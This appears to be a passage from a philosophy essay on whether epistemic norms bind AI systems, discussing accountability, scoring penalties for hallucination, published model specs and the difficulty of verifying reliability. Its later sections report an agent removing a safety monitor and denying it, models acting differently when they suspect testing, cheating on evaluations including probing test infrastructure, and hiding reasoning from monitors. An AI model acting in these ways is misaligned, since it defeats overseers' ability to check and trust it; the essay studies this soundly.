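Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take a more radical view in *The Testimony Gap*. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it to others. They argue that machines cannot bear responsibility and therefore cannot testify. In their view, a machine's output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for that output. They deny that machines can be responsible because they think responsibility requires the possibility of remorse, and that we cannot make sense of remorse in something without an expressive face or body. But they think their argument about testimony works equally well if machines cannot be responsible for some other reason.

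Sparrow and Flenady move quickly from moral responsibility to responsibility for the quality of one's claims, but the example of the psychopathic chemist suggests that one can exist without the other. Their conclusion also seems too strong. A sailor who boards an abandoned ship and finds four old thermometers in agreement has some reason to believe them, although nobody vouches for them. If the sailor accepts responsibility by relying on them, then the pharmacist could close the testimony gap alone by agreeing to answer for whatever the system says, and would become the kind of "liability sink" that Mark DasGupta warned about.

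Altehenger and Menges ask whether it makes sense to blame AI systems, which they distinguish from whether the systems can be blameworthy. They consider systems that have states resembling beliefs and desires and can act on them. They argue that blame has several valuable functions, and that we have some reason, though not a decisive one, to blame anything if doing so would still serve enough of these functions. They exclude retribution because they reject the idea that harming the guilty is good in itself, and they also doubt that blame could harm AI systems. They are more hopeful that blame could change the systems' future behaviour.

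By the same argument, the pharmacist would have some reason to show a system that they trust it less whenever doing so improved its answers. That would not make the system accountable, since pressing the thermometer's button is also useful and the thermometer is not accountable. Kauppinen would probably call usefulness the wrong kind of reason, as he does with encouragement.

### Four ways in which lost trust changes what systems say

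Within a conversation, the pharmacist's doubt becomes part of the text the system responds to, and the system may look for evidence, hedge its answer or withdraw it. If the pharmacist sanctions anyone here, it is the system, because nobody else registers the doubt. This is the closest parallel to Sam in the pub. But if the system has no memory, the effect ends with the conversation, and the next pharmacist may get the same baseless answer. A system that gives way whenever a user expresses doubt will also abandon good answers as readily as bad ones, which suggests that it is responding to pressure and not to having broken a rule.

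Lost trust can also affect a system through training. A developer can collect ratings from users or paid graders and use low ratings to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The model is the obvious candidate for the party being sanctioned, but it may never represent the ratings as a response to anything it did, and the adjusted model is not quite the one that made the mistake.

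When hospitals cancel their contracts, the sanction falls on the developer, which loses revenue. A company has interests and watches its reputation, so it easily meets Butlin and Viebahn's conditions. But revenue encourages accuracy only if customers can recognise accuracy. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. On 4,326 factual questions, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to about 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. Customers who looked only at the share of right answers would choose the version without the safeguard, which was wrong about three times as often.

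A hospital or developer can also withdraw a model. The withdrawn model does not improve, because it makes no more claims, but patients benefit if a better one replaces it. Farmers improve a herd by similar selection, without holding any cow to account. But when a regulator strikes a pharmacist off the register, other pharmacists hear about it and take more care. For withdrawal to influence AI systems in that way, other models would have to learn of it and have something to lose. Otherwise, withdrawal sanctions only the developer, who loses a product.

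### What a wrong answer costs in training

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to how researchers mark tests. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose to make mistakes costly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. If a system has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

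*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3.

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 75%. A system that is 60% sure the drugs are safe together would lose 0.6 points on average by saying so, while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, so the penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. (The 2025 text misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

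Kalai and colleagues designed the scheme for tests, but it could also affect training. Developers choose training data and methods partly by test scores, and they could also use the scheme directly as a reward. A system trained in either way should learn to abstain where the pharmacist's system guessed. One could argue that the penalty holds the system to account, because it follows an error and makes further errors less likely.

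However, this scheme penalises false answers, whether or not they break the norm against unsupported assertion. A system that guesses when it is 40% sure and happens to be right earns a point, although it has broken the norm. A system that is 95% sure on excellent evidence and happens to be wrong loses three points, although on most views it has broken no rule. The scheme favours following the norm only over many questions, and only if the system's confidence reflects its evidence. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) argues that measures of uncertainty do not by themselves distinguish warranted assertion from unwarranted fluency. It proposes that in high-stakes fields a system should assert or deny something only if it can present a certificate of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest, and should otherwise answer "undetermined". Penalising a system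 for asserting without a certificate would match the norm more closely.

Even a penalty applied exactly when the system broke the norm might only modify the system. If Sam's friends could adjust his brain while he slept so that he speculated less, he would follow the norm better, but they would have bypassed his judgement instead of appealing to it. A negative score doesn't show that the system has suffered a loss, either. Kalai and colleagues point out that one can create the same incentives without deducting any points, by awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a mistake.

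A model can make more use of its judgement when it can read the penalty for a mistake. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each question and tested leading models of late 2025 from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Without any retraining, the models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often. When a mistake lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better never to answer.

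However, the models were responding to a rule of the test, not to a loss of trust. Under the same rule, a student who is 80% sure and answers wrongly loses three marks, but no sensible examiner trusts her less for it. The rule would reflect lost trust if someone made it stricter because of earlier violations. For instance, after the research agent gave several baseless answers, the pharmacist might tell it to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and explain why. If the agent then behaved exactly as it would have without the explanation, the pharmacist would have adjusted its behavior without holding it to account.

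## Could epistemic norms bind a system that cannot be held to account?

Step 1 of the argument ties epistemic norms to accountability, as Kauppinen does in his definition of a norm. If we drop that connection, the pharmacist's system might still have broken a rule when it called two drugs safe together without any basis, even if nobody can hold it to account. We would then need another explanation of what it means for a rule to bind something. Philosophers have looked for one in a thing's purpose, the duties of whoever looks after it, and the expectations of a community.

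### Standards that come from function

Tyler Burge holds that the natural function of perceptual states and beliefs is to represent the world accurately, which illusions fail to do. Burge calls the standards that follow from such functions "natural norms". A creature can fall short of them without understanding them or being able to do better. For example, a bird that flies into a clean window has misperceived what lies ahead, even though nobody could explain the mistake to it.

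On this view, a standard binds a thing if it follows from the thing's function. Growers can change the standard for apples by agreeing to prize green ones over red ones, but no agreement could make a heart that barely pumps healthy. A standard that follows from function also applies before anyone knows about it. Hearts were failing long before William Harvey showed in 1628 that they drive blood around the body. So if the functions of AI systems also create standards, as Simion and Kelp think, a system can fall short of one even if nobody has ever measured its reliability.

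Kauppinen objects to calling the standards for how well a heart beats "norms", since a heart is not answerable for beating badly. He counts such standards as evaluative. He adds that even if some feature makes a belief epistemically good, it doesn't follow that a norm requires us to have beliefs with that feature.

Burge could give up the word and keep the rest of the view. Lucky answers are a harder problem, because they represent the world accurately and so meet the standard. Burge also recognises standards for how well a creature forms a belief, given its limitations, and a baseless answer might fail one of those. But for an AI system, we would first have to decide what counts as producing an answer properly. A system trained to produce likely text may have arrived at its baseless answer in the same way as all its others.

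### What ought to be, and what someone ought to do

In the 1960s the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour, and its keeper ought to wind it. The keeper has to understand what winding is and when to do it in order to follow the rule about winding, while the clock doesn't have to understand anything. Sellars thought the two kinds of rule are connected, because if a clock ought to strike on the hour, then, other things being equal and where possible, someone ought to make sure it does.

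Matthew Chrisman, in "Ought to Believe" (2008), used this distinction to answer the worry that nobody can choose their beliefs. Belief is a state, not an action, so the claim that you ought to believe what your evidence supports resembles the claim about the clock. It can be true even if you cannot believe things at will, and it still gives other people, such as parents and teachers, a reason to help you reach that state.

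Similarly, the pharmacist's system ought to be one that calls drugs safe together only when something supports the claim. Its developer therefore ought to do what it can to make it so, perhaps by rewarding supported answers in training. The hospital might connect the system to an interaction database. The rule about how the system ought to be applies to the system, as the rule about striking applies to the clock, but only the developer and the hospital are required to act.

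A system can fall short even when its developer has done everything it should. A company might test a system carefully for years and still release one that occasionally gives answers without any basis. A developer can also neglect its duty without the system falling short, as when a company tests nothing and, by luck, releases a system that always has support for its answers. So a baseless answer gives the pharmacist a reason to ask what the developer did, but does not prove that the developer did too little.

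The developer's duty may not be an epistemic one, either. By Kauppinen's test, a keeper who lets a clock run down breaks an epistemic norm only if the neglect makes the keeper less trustworthy as a source. Usually it doesn't, since the keeper may still be an excellent judge of the time. Most of a developer's duties to its users are likewise moral, professional or legal. Epistemic norms do apply to what the developer says. If it advertised the system as accurate on drug interactions without evidence, its customers should believe its other claims a little less.

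Sellars had language learning in mind, and his account allows a learner to become a keeper. At first, a child ought to say "red" when shown something red only in the sense that a clock ought to strike, and the duty to act belongs to her parents. Once she understands the rule, she can correct herself and teach it to others. Some AI systems already do part of a keeper's work. A research agent might, for example, check other agents' claims against the papers they cite and send back the unsupported ones. If it understands what it is checking for, a rule about what to do might bind it directly. But doing a keeper's task does not prove such understanding, since a thermostat can take over the task of tending a boiler without understanding it.

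### What a community expects

Peter Graham argues that epistemic norms can be social norms. He draws on Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a group has a social norm when enough members prefer to follow a rule, provided that others follow it and think they should too. Speakers often have something to gain by misleading people or by not checking what they say, and norms of truthful and informative speech help explain why listeners can still learn so much from them.

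On this account, a rule binds someone if their community expects them to follow it. This still seems to require accountability because, as Kauppinen notes, a social norm apparently needs enough people who are disposed to sanction a breach or who think a sanction appropriate. But they can sanction someone other than the one whose behaviour the norm governs. In many towns, people expect dogs not to foul the pavement, and when a dog does, passers-by glare at its owner. Pharmacists could likewise come to expect AI systems not to give baseless answers, and think less of hospitals that use careless systems.

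Such a norm would bind the people who deploy the system, even though it would be about the system's behaviour. On Bicchieri's account, for the norm to bind the system as it binds a speaker, the system would need something like a preference for following the rule that depended on what it expected others to do and think. An agent that checked its sources because it expected its users to disapprove if it didn't might come close.

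Social norms also vary between groups. Suppose the staff of a company admire quick, confident answers and don't mind if many are baseless. Their chatbot doesn't break their norms by giving such answers. Anyone who thinks the answers are still faulty needs a standard that doesn't depend on what the staff expect. Kauppinen would say that even a community with stricter habits might have only a social norm about evidence, if its members ridiculed people who broke it but never believed them any less.

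### Writing the norms down

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, proposes writing epistemic norms for AI systems. Language models already rate arguments and judge how credible sources are, so they follow some policy, but nobody has stated it. If developers made the policy explicit, other people could inspect it, object to it and help revise it.

Loi's main evidence comes from an exploratory audit in which Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, rated political arguments attributed to different people. The model marked down an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional debt limit when the supposed author was a Social Democrat, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. An unexpected position had the opposite effect in another conversation, where the model marked up an argument for reforming the limit when the supposed author was a fiscal conservative, because his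 change of mind made the case more convincing. The model also stated conflicting principles, writing in one conversation that an argument's strength does not depend on who makes it and in another that it is important to consider the source.

The ratings in each audit conversation could influence one another, so Loi ran a preregistered study that collected 2,976 usable ratings from six systems, each in a separate request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the same national-security argument, word for word, an average of 0.359 out of 1 when the named source was CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and 0.639 when it was College Republicans, a student group. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names, so the effect of the name depended on what the argument said and wasn't a general preference for College Republicans. The study didn't test arguments without a named source, so it doesn't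 show whether one name lowered the rating or the other raised it.

Loi leaves room for models to consider sources. The author's name is irrelevant to a mathematical proof, but most of what a model reads is testimony it cannot check. If a drug company reports that its own product is dangerous when taken with a common painkiller, the admission may deserve extra weight because it goes against the company's interests. In Loi's view, the mistake is to treat three questions as one: how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it. For example, the national-security argument is just as good even if CODEPINK is unlikely to have made it.

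Loi therefore proposes eight principles. Under one, systems should express exactly as much confidence as they are entitled to. Under another, they should show whether a claim comes from training, inference or a retrieved document. To test a principle, Loi adapts Scanlon's moral theory and asks whether people who want inquiry to be cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject that principle. A policy of overstating confidence fails because the people it misleads could object.

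These norms do not presuppose that AI systems have real beliefs. Loi uses words such as "belief" to interpret what the systems do, and applies the norms to observable behaviour, such as how a system weighs evidence and expresses confidence. That behaviour affects human inquiry whether or not the system really believes anything. This seems right, and it means we can work out what a good policy would be before we settle what AI systems are. But a policy for a system can be justified without giving the system a duty. If a town's residents reasonably reject a plan to run a noisy machine at night, the duty to respond falls on the machine's owner, not on the machine.

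Some of Loi's principles would be harder to apply to a mere machine, because they require systems to answer challenges with reasons and to revise their policies in response to good reasons but not to pressure alone. A system that could do this would have much of what a partner in inquiry needs. Loi's studies did not test whether current models can do this, since nobody in the audit challenged the ratings.

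### When may a machine give a flat answer?

In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Michael Jülich proposes a stricter rule than Loi's principles. In high-stakes fields, a system must answer "undetermined" unless it can present a certificate of its grounds. Jülich holds machines to a stricter rule than people because journalists and experts are usually identifiable and can answer for their claims afterwards through corrections, legal liability and damage to their reputations. A machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly accountable for it, so he thinks its grounds must be open to challenge when the machine gives it.

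If that is right, a lack of accountability is a reason to impose a rule, whereas in the five-step argument it is a reason to think that no rule applies. The two positions are compatible because Jülich is stating a condition on the design of machines that speak in public, which he says does not depend on whether language models can assert anything. He also distinguishes grounds from responsibility, since a certificate does not make anyone responsible for a claim, and accepting responsibility for a claim does not supply grounds for it.

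A denial needs a certificate just as an assertion does. Suppose the pharmacist's system searches an interaction database and finds no entry for the two drugs. Researchers may have studied the combination and found no problem, or nobody may have studied it. Under Jülich's rule, the system could deny that the drugs interact only in the first case, and would have to answer "undetermined" in the second. Adding "probably" to the denial would not help if the pharmacist would still take it as a verdict. A good average record would not be enough either, because it doesn't show what supports this particular answer.

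The drawback is that the system will leave some questions open. Jülich argues that, under certain assumptions, a system that gave a certified yes or no in every case would be a procedure for deciding every case, and many questions have no such procedure available. A hospital that insisted on a yes or no every time would therefore get some answers without proper grounds, unless it kept the hard questions away from the system. Even with a good certificate, a human decision remains. In Jülich's main example, a chatbot judges whether a cabinet secretary's corruption was serious, using a threshold of $500,000. Citizens may accept the evidence and still dispute the threshold, which the institution that set it has to defend.

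### What developers ask of their models

Two leading companies have published rules for their own models. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models basically never to lie to or actively deceive the people they deal with. Claude should also be calibrated, meaning its confidence should match its evidence, and open about how confident it is. These demands apply to sincere assertions and not, for example, to lines in a role-play a user has set up. The pharmacist's question was sincere, and a confident answer with no basis would fall short of what Anthropic asks.

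OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of those values is honesty and transparency, which requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Models should approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for one side of an argument, but the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Such rules can still express epistemic norms, just as a rule against unsupported assertion can hold between friends even though one may ask the other for a wild guess.

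Both companies wrote for models they do not yet fully trust. Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence available to them, even when Claude has evidence they lack. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight for now, because training is imperfect and a model might have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it. It says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI similarly asks its models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, to make their actions legible, and to flag any evidence that they are misaligned.

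A defender of the five-step argument might wonder why the companies wrote rules of honesty for their systems if epistemic norms do not bind a system until somebody has verified its reliability. The companies' caution is a good reason to write the rules, but it is little evidence of whom the rules bind. Engineers also set strict limits for an untested engine, and nobody concludes that the engine has obligations.

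### Whom do the rules bind?

The documents might describe a design target, bind the developer, or bind the system. These readings differ on what a baseless answer would count as, and on what would change if the developer rewrote the documents to allow such answers.

| Reading | What is a baseless answer? | What if the developer rewrites the rule to allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The document describes a design target | A shortfall, as when a car uses more fuel than its designers planned | The answer meets the new target |
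| The document binds the developer | A reason to ask whether the developer kept its word | The developer may have broken a promise |
| The document binds the system | Something that counts against the system itself | That depends on where the rule gets its force |

The companies' own descriptions mostly fit the first reading. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the Spec a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI had earlier reported overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. Measuring compliance is consistent with treating the Spec as either a target or a set of norms, since police forces also count how many drivers keep to the speed limit.

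The second reading also has some support. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec contains the company's public commitments about training and deployment as well as instructions for models. If OpenAI secretly trained a model to hide its uncertainty, it would have misled everyone who relied on its public description, even if the training failed and the model stayed honest. Those people would have a complaint against OpenAI that a mere target could not explain, because the honest model would have met the target. Since the complaint concerns a misleading statement, it might be moral or legal as well as epistemic.

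Evidence for the third reading comes mainly from Anthropic. The company wrote *Claude's Constitution* with Claude as its primary audience, and much of the text explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, which suggests that Anthropic treats Claude as able to respond to reasons. However, the document is also central to Claude's training and directly shapes its behaviour, so Claude might conform to it without taking its explanations as reasons.

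Sellars described a case between following a rule and conforming to it by accident. A small child says "red" at the right times because her parents follow a rule about how she ought to speak, and they correct her until she does. The rule explains her behaviour, although she does not yet follow it herself. A model's honesty could be like this. Its developers rewarded answers that conformed to a rule they had in mind, and produced a model whose answers mostly conform.

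To tell whether a model follows the rule itself, researchers would have to test it on cases where habit and understanding lead to different answers. They could ask the model to find baseless claims in its own earlier answers, including claims that turned out to be true, or see whether it applied the rule to an unfamiliar kind of source. Easy cases don't help, because a model can get them right by habit. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have overdetermined answers, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, success on similar examples would also be poor evidence that a model understood the rule.

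A week before it published the revised Spec, OpenAI disclosed an incident in which, as Constantin reports, one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The agent plainly missed the design target, and people can reasonably ask OpenAI about its safeguards. Whether the denial also counts against the agent, as a lie would count against an employee, depends on whether the agent understood at all what it had done and the rule it was breaking.

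Even if an AI system follows its developer's document, the document may bind it only as an order. A hospital's handbook might require its pharmacists to wear blue and forbid them to guess at doses. If the hospital deleted both rules, the pharmacists could wear what they liked, but guessing at doses would be as bad as before, because the handbook never created that rule. An epistemic norm against baseless assertion would bind an AI system in the same way, if it bound the system at all. Anthropic and OpenAI could state such a norm and train their models to respect it, but they could not bring it into force by publishing it or release their models from it by deleting it.

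## Why can developers and users not yet establish how reliable a system is?

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to be open about uncertainty, but how often a model follows that rule has to be measured. The developer of the pharmacist's system can ask it questions about drug combinations and count the wrong answers, but the test needs a very large number of questions, and its results apply to real use only if several assumptions hold.

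### How many questions does a test need?

Suppose the system gets an unknown share *p* of questions wrong. A tester asks it *n* questions that are independent, meaning that a mistake on one does not make a mistake on another any likelier. The chance of seeing no mistakes at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a certain value of *p* would make a clean run less than 5% likely, the tester can reject that value. The largest error rate the tester cannot reject is the solution of

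(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean answers, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean answers, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4,700 answers to show an error rate below one in 1,000.

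An error rate of one in 1,000 is a reasonable requirement. If a hospital's pharmacists asked the system 100 questions a day, they would still get a wrong answer about every ten days. Yet published tests are often far too small to show that a system meets this requirement. Ceylan and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 on 101 intensive-care patients. Even if it had made no mistakes, they could have concluded only that it fails on fewer than about 3% of such patients.

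A test also needs a large number of questions of each kind that matters. Suppose 5% of a hospital's questions concern intensive care. A test of 3,000 questions in the same proportions includes 150 about intensive care. If the system makes no errors on those 150, the test shows only that its error rate in intensive care is below 2%.

Asking a system about the same 60 drug combinations in 50 different ways yields 3,000 answers but far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, since a system that is wrong about a combination once will probably be wrong about it repeatedly. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, ran into this problem when testing software that sets how confidently a small language model expresses its answers. One version met its targets when Cochinescu treated each conversation as a separate trial. But all the conversations drew on the same 60 facts, and once the analysis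 accounted for that, the data were no longer sufficient to show whether the version had met its targets.

### Do test questions resemble real ones?

A developer can infer how reliable a system will be in real use from an error-free test only if the test questions resemble the ones people ask. Questions from a hospital ward contain abbreviations, leave out the patient's kidney function, or come at the end of a long conversation about something else. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus points out that a chatbot's accuracy depends on the topic and the exact wording of the prompt, and doubts that a single percentage of true answers would mean much.

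Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on a famous test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, responded to this risk by giving private test sets more weight in its main index. It also dropped a well-known science test because leading models had reached the limit of what the test could measure. A drug-interaction test that a developer published in full would soon have the same weaknesses.

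Even a perfect set of questions tests only one version of a system. Magnus calls chatbots moving targets, because engineers may retrain or adjust them between conversations. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved generally, or someone may have fixed only that answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's overall index, but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. A hospital that had tested the old version on such questions would have been wrong to assume that the new one was at least as good at answering them.

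### Can anyone check the answers?

To count mistakes, the developer needs to know the right answers. Reference works on drug interactions disagree with one another, which is one reason Ceylan and colleagues treated UpToDate as a comparator and not as the truth. Suppose an answer key is wrong about 1% of the combinations it lists. On 3,000 questions, a perfect system would appear to make about 30 mistakes. The developer could pay experts to check those 30, but nobody would check the cases where the system and the key made the same error. Such shared errors are quite possible if the system learned from the same reference works.

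Checking answers also takes a lot of expert time. If a specialist needs ten minutes to check each answer, 3,000 answers take 500 hours. Checking 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and by then the developer will have replaced the model.

### How often do models guess?

Tests can be informative even when they fall well short of verifying a system's reliability. Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, which consists of factual questions on a broad range of topics and allows a model to decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

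Artificial Analysis reported that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more right answers on this test than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so even models that know a great deal can still guess often.

Of the questions a model doesn't get right, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining is easy to mistake for the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One answers 59% of the other 400 wrongly and declines the rest, so it gives 836 answers, of which 236, or 28%, are wrong. The other answers 4% of them wrongly and declines the rest, so it gives 616 answers, of which 16, or just under 3%, are wrong. A user who knew only that each model got 600 questions right would have no reason to prefer either.

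These figures only roughly indicate how often the models violate the norm against baseless assertion, because wrong answers and baseless answers only partly overlap. The questions also cover so many subjects that the pharmacist cannot tell from the figures how often any of these models would be wrong about drugs.

### Do systems behave in tests as they do in use?

Tests of AI systems may now show how the systems behave when they suspect they are being tested, much as a driving examiner sees how people drive when an examiner is in the car. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test that puts a model in a situation where it could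 misbehave and records whether it does.

A model can consider that it might be under test without concluding that it is or acting any differently. Anthropic's audits provide some evidence of how often models go further. An investigator used tools that partly reveal a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's choices. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that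 awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

Both sets of tests concern misconduct, not knowledge of pharmacology. A plain question about two drugs looks much the same in a test as on a ward, so the model has fewer cues that it is being tested and perhaps less reason to respond differently. Different behaviour in tests is a greater worry with a research agent that can decide how much work to do. If the agent consults three databases when a task looks like a test and one when it looks routine, its test results will overstate its reliability in routine work.

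Models can also get good scores by cheating. AISI looks for this with an automated monitor, and treats the number of attempts it finds as a lower bound because the monitor can miss some. In one cyber-security test that was accidentally impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing infrastructure. A model that found the answer key to a drug-interaction test could score 3,000 out of 3,000. The rule of 3/*n* would then give an upper bound of 0.1% on its error rate, which would be worthless because the model had copied the answers.

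### Can developers read how a system reached its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text faithfully showed how the model arrived at each answer, a developer could read it to find unsupported answers. A test would need fewer questions, because the developer could recognize a guess even when it was right.

This source of evidence is getting weaker. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's measurements of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Such a model could also settle a question about two drugs without leaving any trace of how it reached its answer.

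AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. This shows what models can do when explicitly instructed, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models omit such things in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on these tests, that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. They found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

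None of these obstacles looks permanent. With a hospital's permission, a developer could have the system answer real questions from the wards and keep the answers hidden until specialists graded them. The system would then have few signs that it was being tested. But the grading would still take thousands of hours, and the result would apply only to one version of the system in one type of hospital.

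### What can a user go on?

The pharmacist has fewer resources than the developer. They cannot ask the model thousands of questions, may not know which version is answering, and have not seen its training data. Unlike the developer, they know their patients, but that helps only if they have some way of judging the answer.

Magnus argues that chatbots undermine, to some extent, five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online. One is to ask whether the source is an authority, and another is to ask whether it writes like someone who knows the subject. The second works fairly well for people, because those who learn the language of pharmacology usually learn some pharmacology too, but a language model can produce the style without the knowledge. Checking whether the claim itself is plausible works better, but it mostly rules out absurd answers, and a claim that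 two drugs are safe together never sounds absurd.

People also test a source on what they already know and, if it does well, believe it about the rest. Magnus explains that this normally works because it would be a strange coincidence if a person's competence ended exactly where the questioner's did. The same reasoning helps explain why a hospital can hire a pharmacist on the strength of exams with a few hundred questions. But a model's competence may be much more uneven. Magnus found that ChatGPT gave a good account of a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then, in the same conversation, a confident but terrible account of a closely related thesis that few people had written about. A pharmacist who tests the system on ten familiar drug combinations therefore learns little about how it will do on an unfamiliar one.

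The remaining method is to consult several sources. Asking several chatbots has limited use if they share the same faults, and Magnus asks why anyone who also consults a traditional source should bother with the chatbot.

Magnus finished the article in 2024 and drew its examples from ChatGPT 3.5, which could not look anything up. Many systems can now search databases and cite what they find, so a user can judge the authority of the cited source. But citations alone are not enough. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* holds that users must be able to tell whether a source supports the specific claim, and to challenge the answer if it doesn't. It also says systems should tell users what to do about a limitation, such as which detail to check before acting, and keep that warning in place when the user presses for a simple yes. By these standards, even a correct answer can fail its user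 if the system overstated its certainty. The pharmacist's system offered nothing to inspect and no warning, so the pharmacist had no good grounds for relying on it at the time, whatever its error rate.

### Testing an answer without knowing the right one

There is still something a user can do with only the system to hand. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to find out how far a recommendation holds up when nobody has the right answer. They put the same choice between two options to a model many times, in four tiers of tests, and watch for reversals. Applied to the choice between painkiller A and painkiller B for adults on a blood thinner, the tiers would work like this:

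| Tier | What changes | Example | Result if the model reverses itself here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Ask the same question again in a fresh session | No Warrant |
| 1 | The wording or the order of the options | Ask which is worse, or name B before A | No Warrant |
| 2 | The case becomes narrower | Adults over 80 on a blood thinner | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The case becomes broader, or shifts to a related one | All patients on a blood thinner | Basic Warrant |

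A recommendation that passes all four tiers receives Strong Warrant. A reversal in tier 2 or 3 is not necessarily an error. If the model recommends A for adults in general but B for those over 80, both recommendations may be right, and the pharmacist has learned that the patient's age matters.

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven models with 100 everyday and professional questions, such as whether hotels are usually nicer near the airport or in a resort area. Each model answered every question ten more times as originally worded, then answered about four reworded versions, eight narrower ones and eight broader or related ones. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, received No Warrant on 81 questions. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, received No Warrant on 25 and Strong Warrant on 36.

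To test whether these categories were meaningful, Vardi and Sedoc put each question to about 20 people. People agreed more on questions where a model's answer had stronger warrant. The relationship was clear for six of the seven models, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. This is only indirect evidence, because people can agree on something false. They can also disagree when one side is right. For example, people split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while two Claude models stuck to their answer throughout.

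A second study comes closer to measuring accuracy. Subject experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions and assigned each one to a category in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the experts' category 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1 Nano 30%. On the 30 questions for which the experts preferred one of the options, every model answer that got past tiers 0 and 1 was the option they preferred. That result is impressive, but six models and 30 questions give at most 180 cases, which are far from independent. By the rule of 3/*n*, even 180 independent cases would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 2%.

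The tests seem to catch something that a model's stated confidence misses. Two models were asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 for one with 1,000. Both gave answers with a stated confidence of 100%, then reversed them when asked again. Cochinescu's very small model showed a similar pattern. Agreement among eight repeated answers gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one about 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probability the model assigned to its own words did so only 41% of the time. This result comes from one model and 60 facts, so it mainly shows that confidence can mislead.

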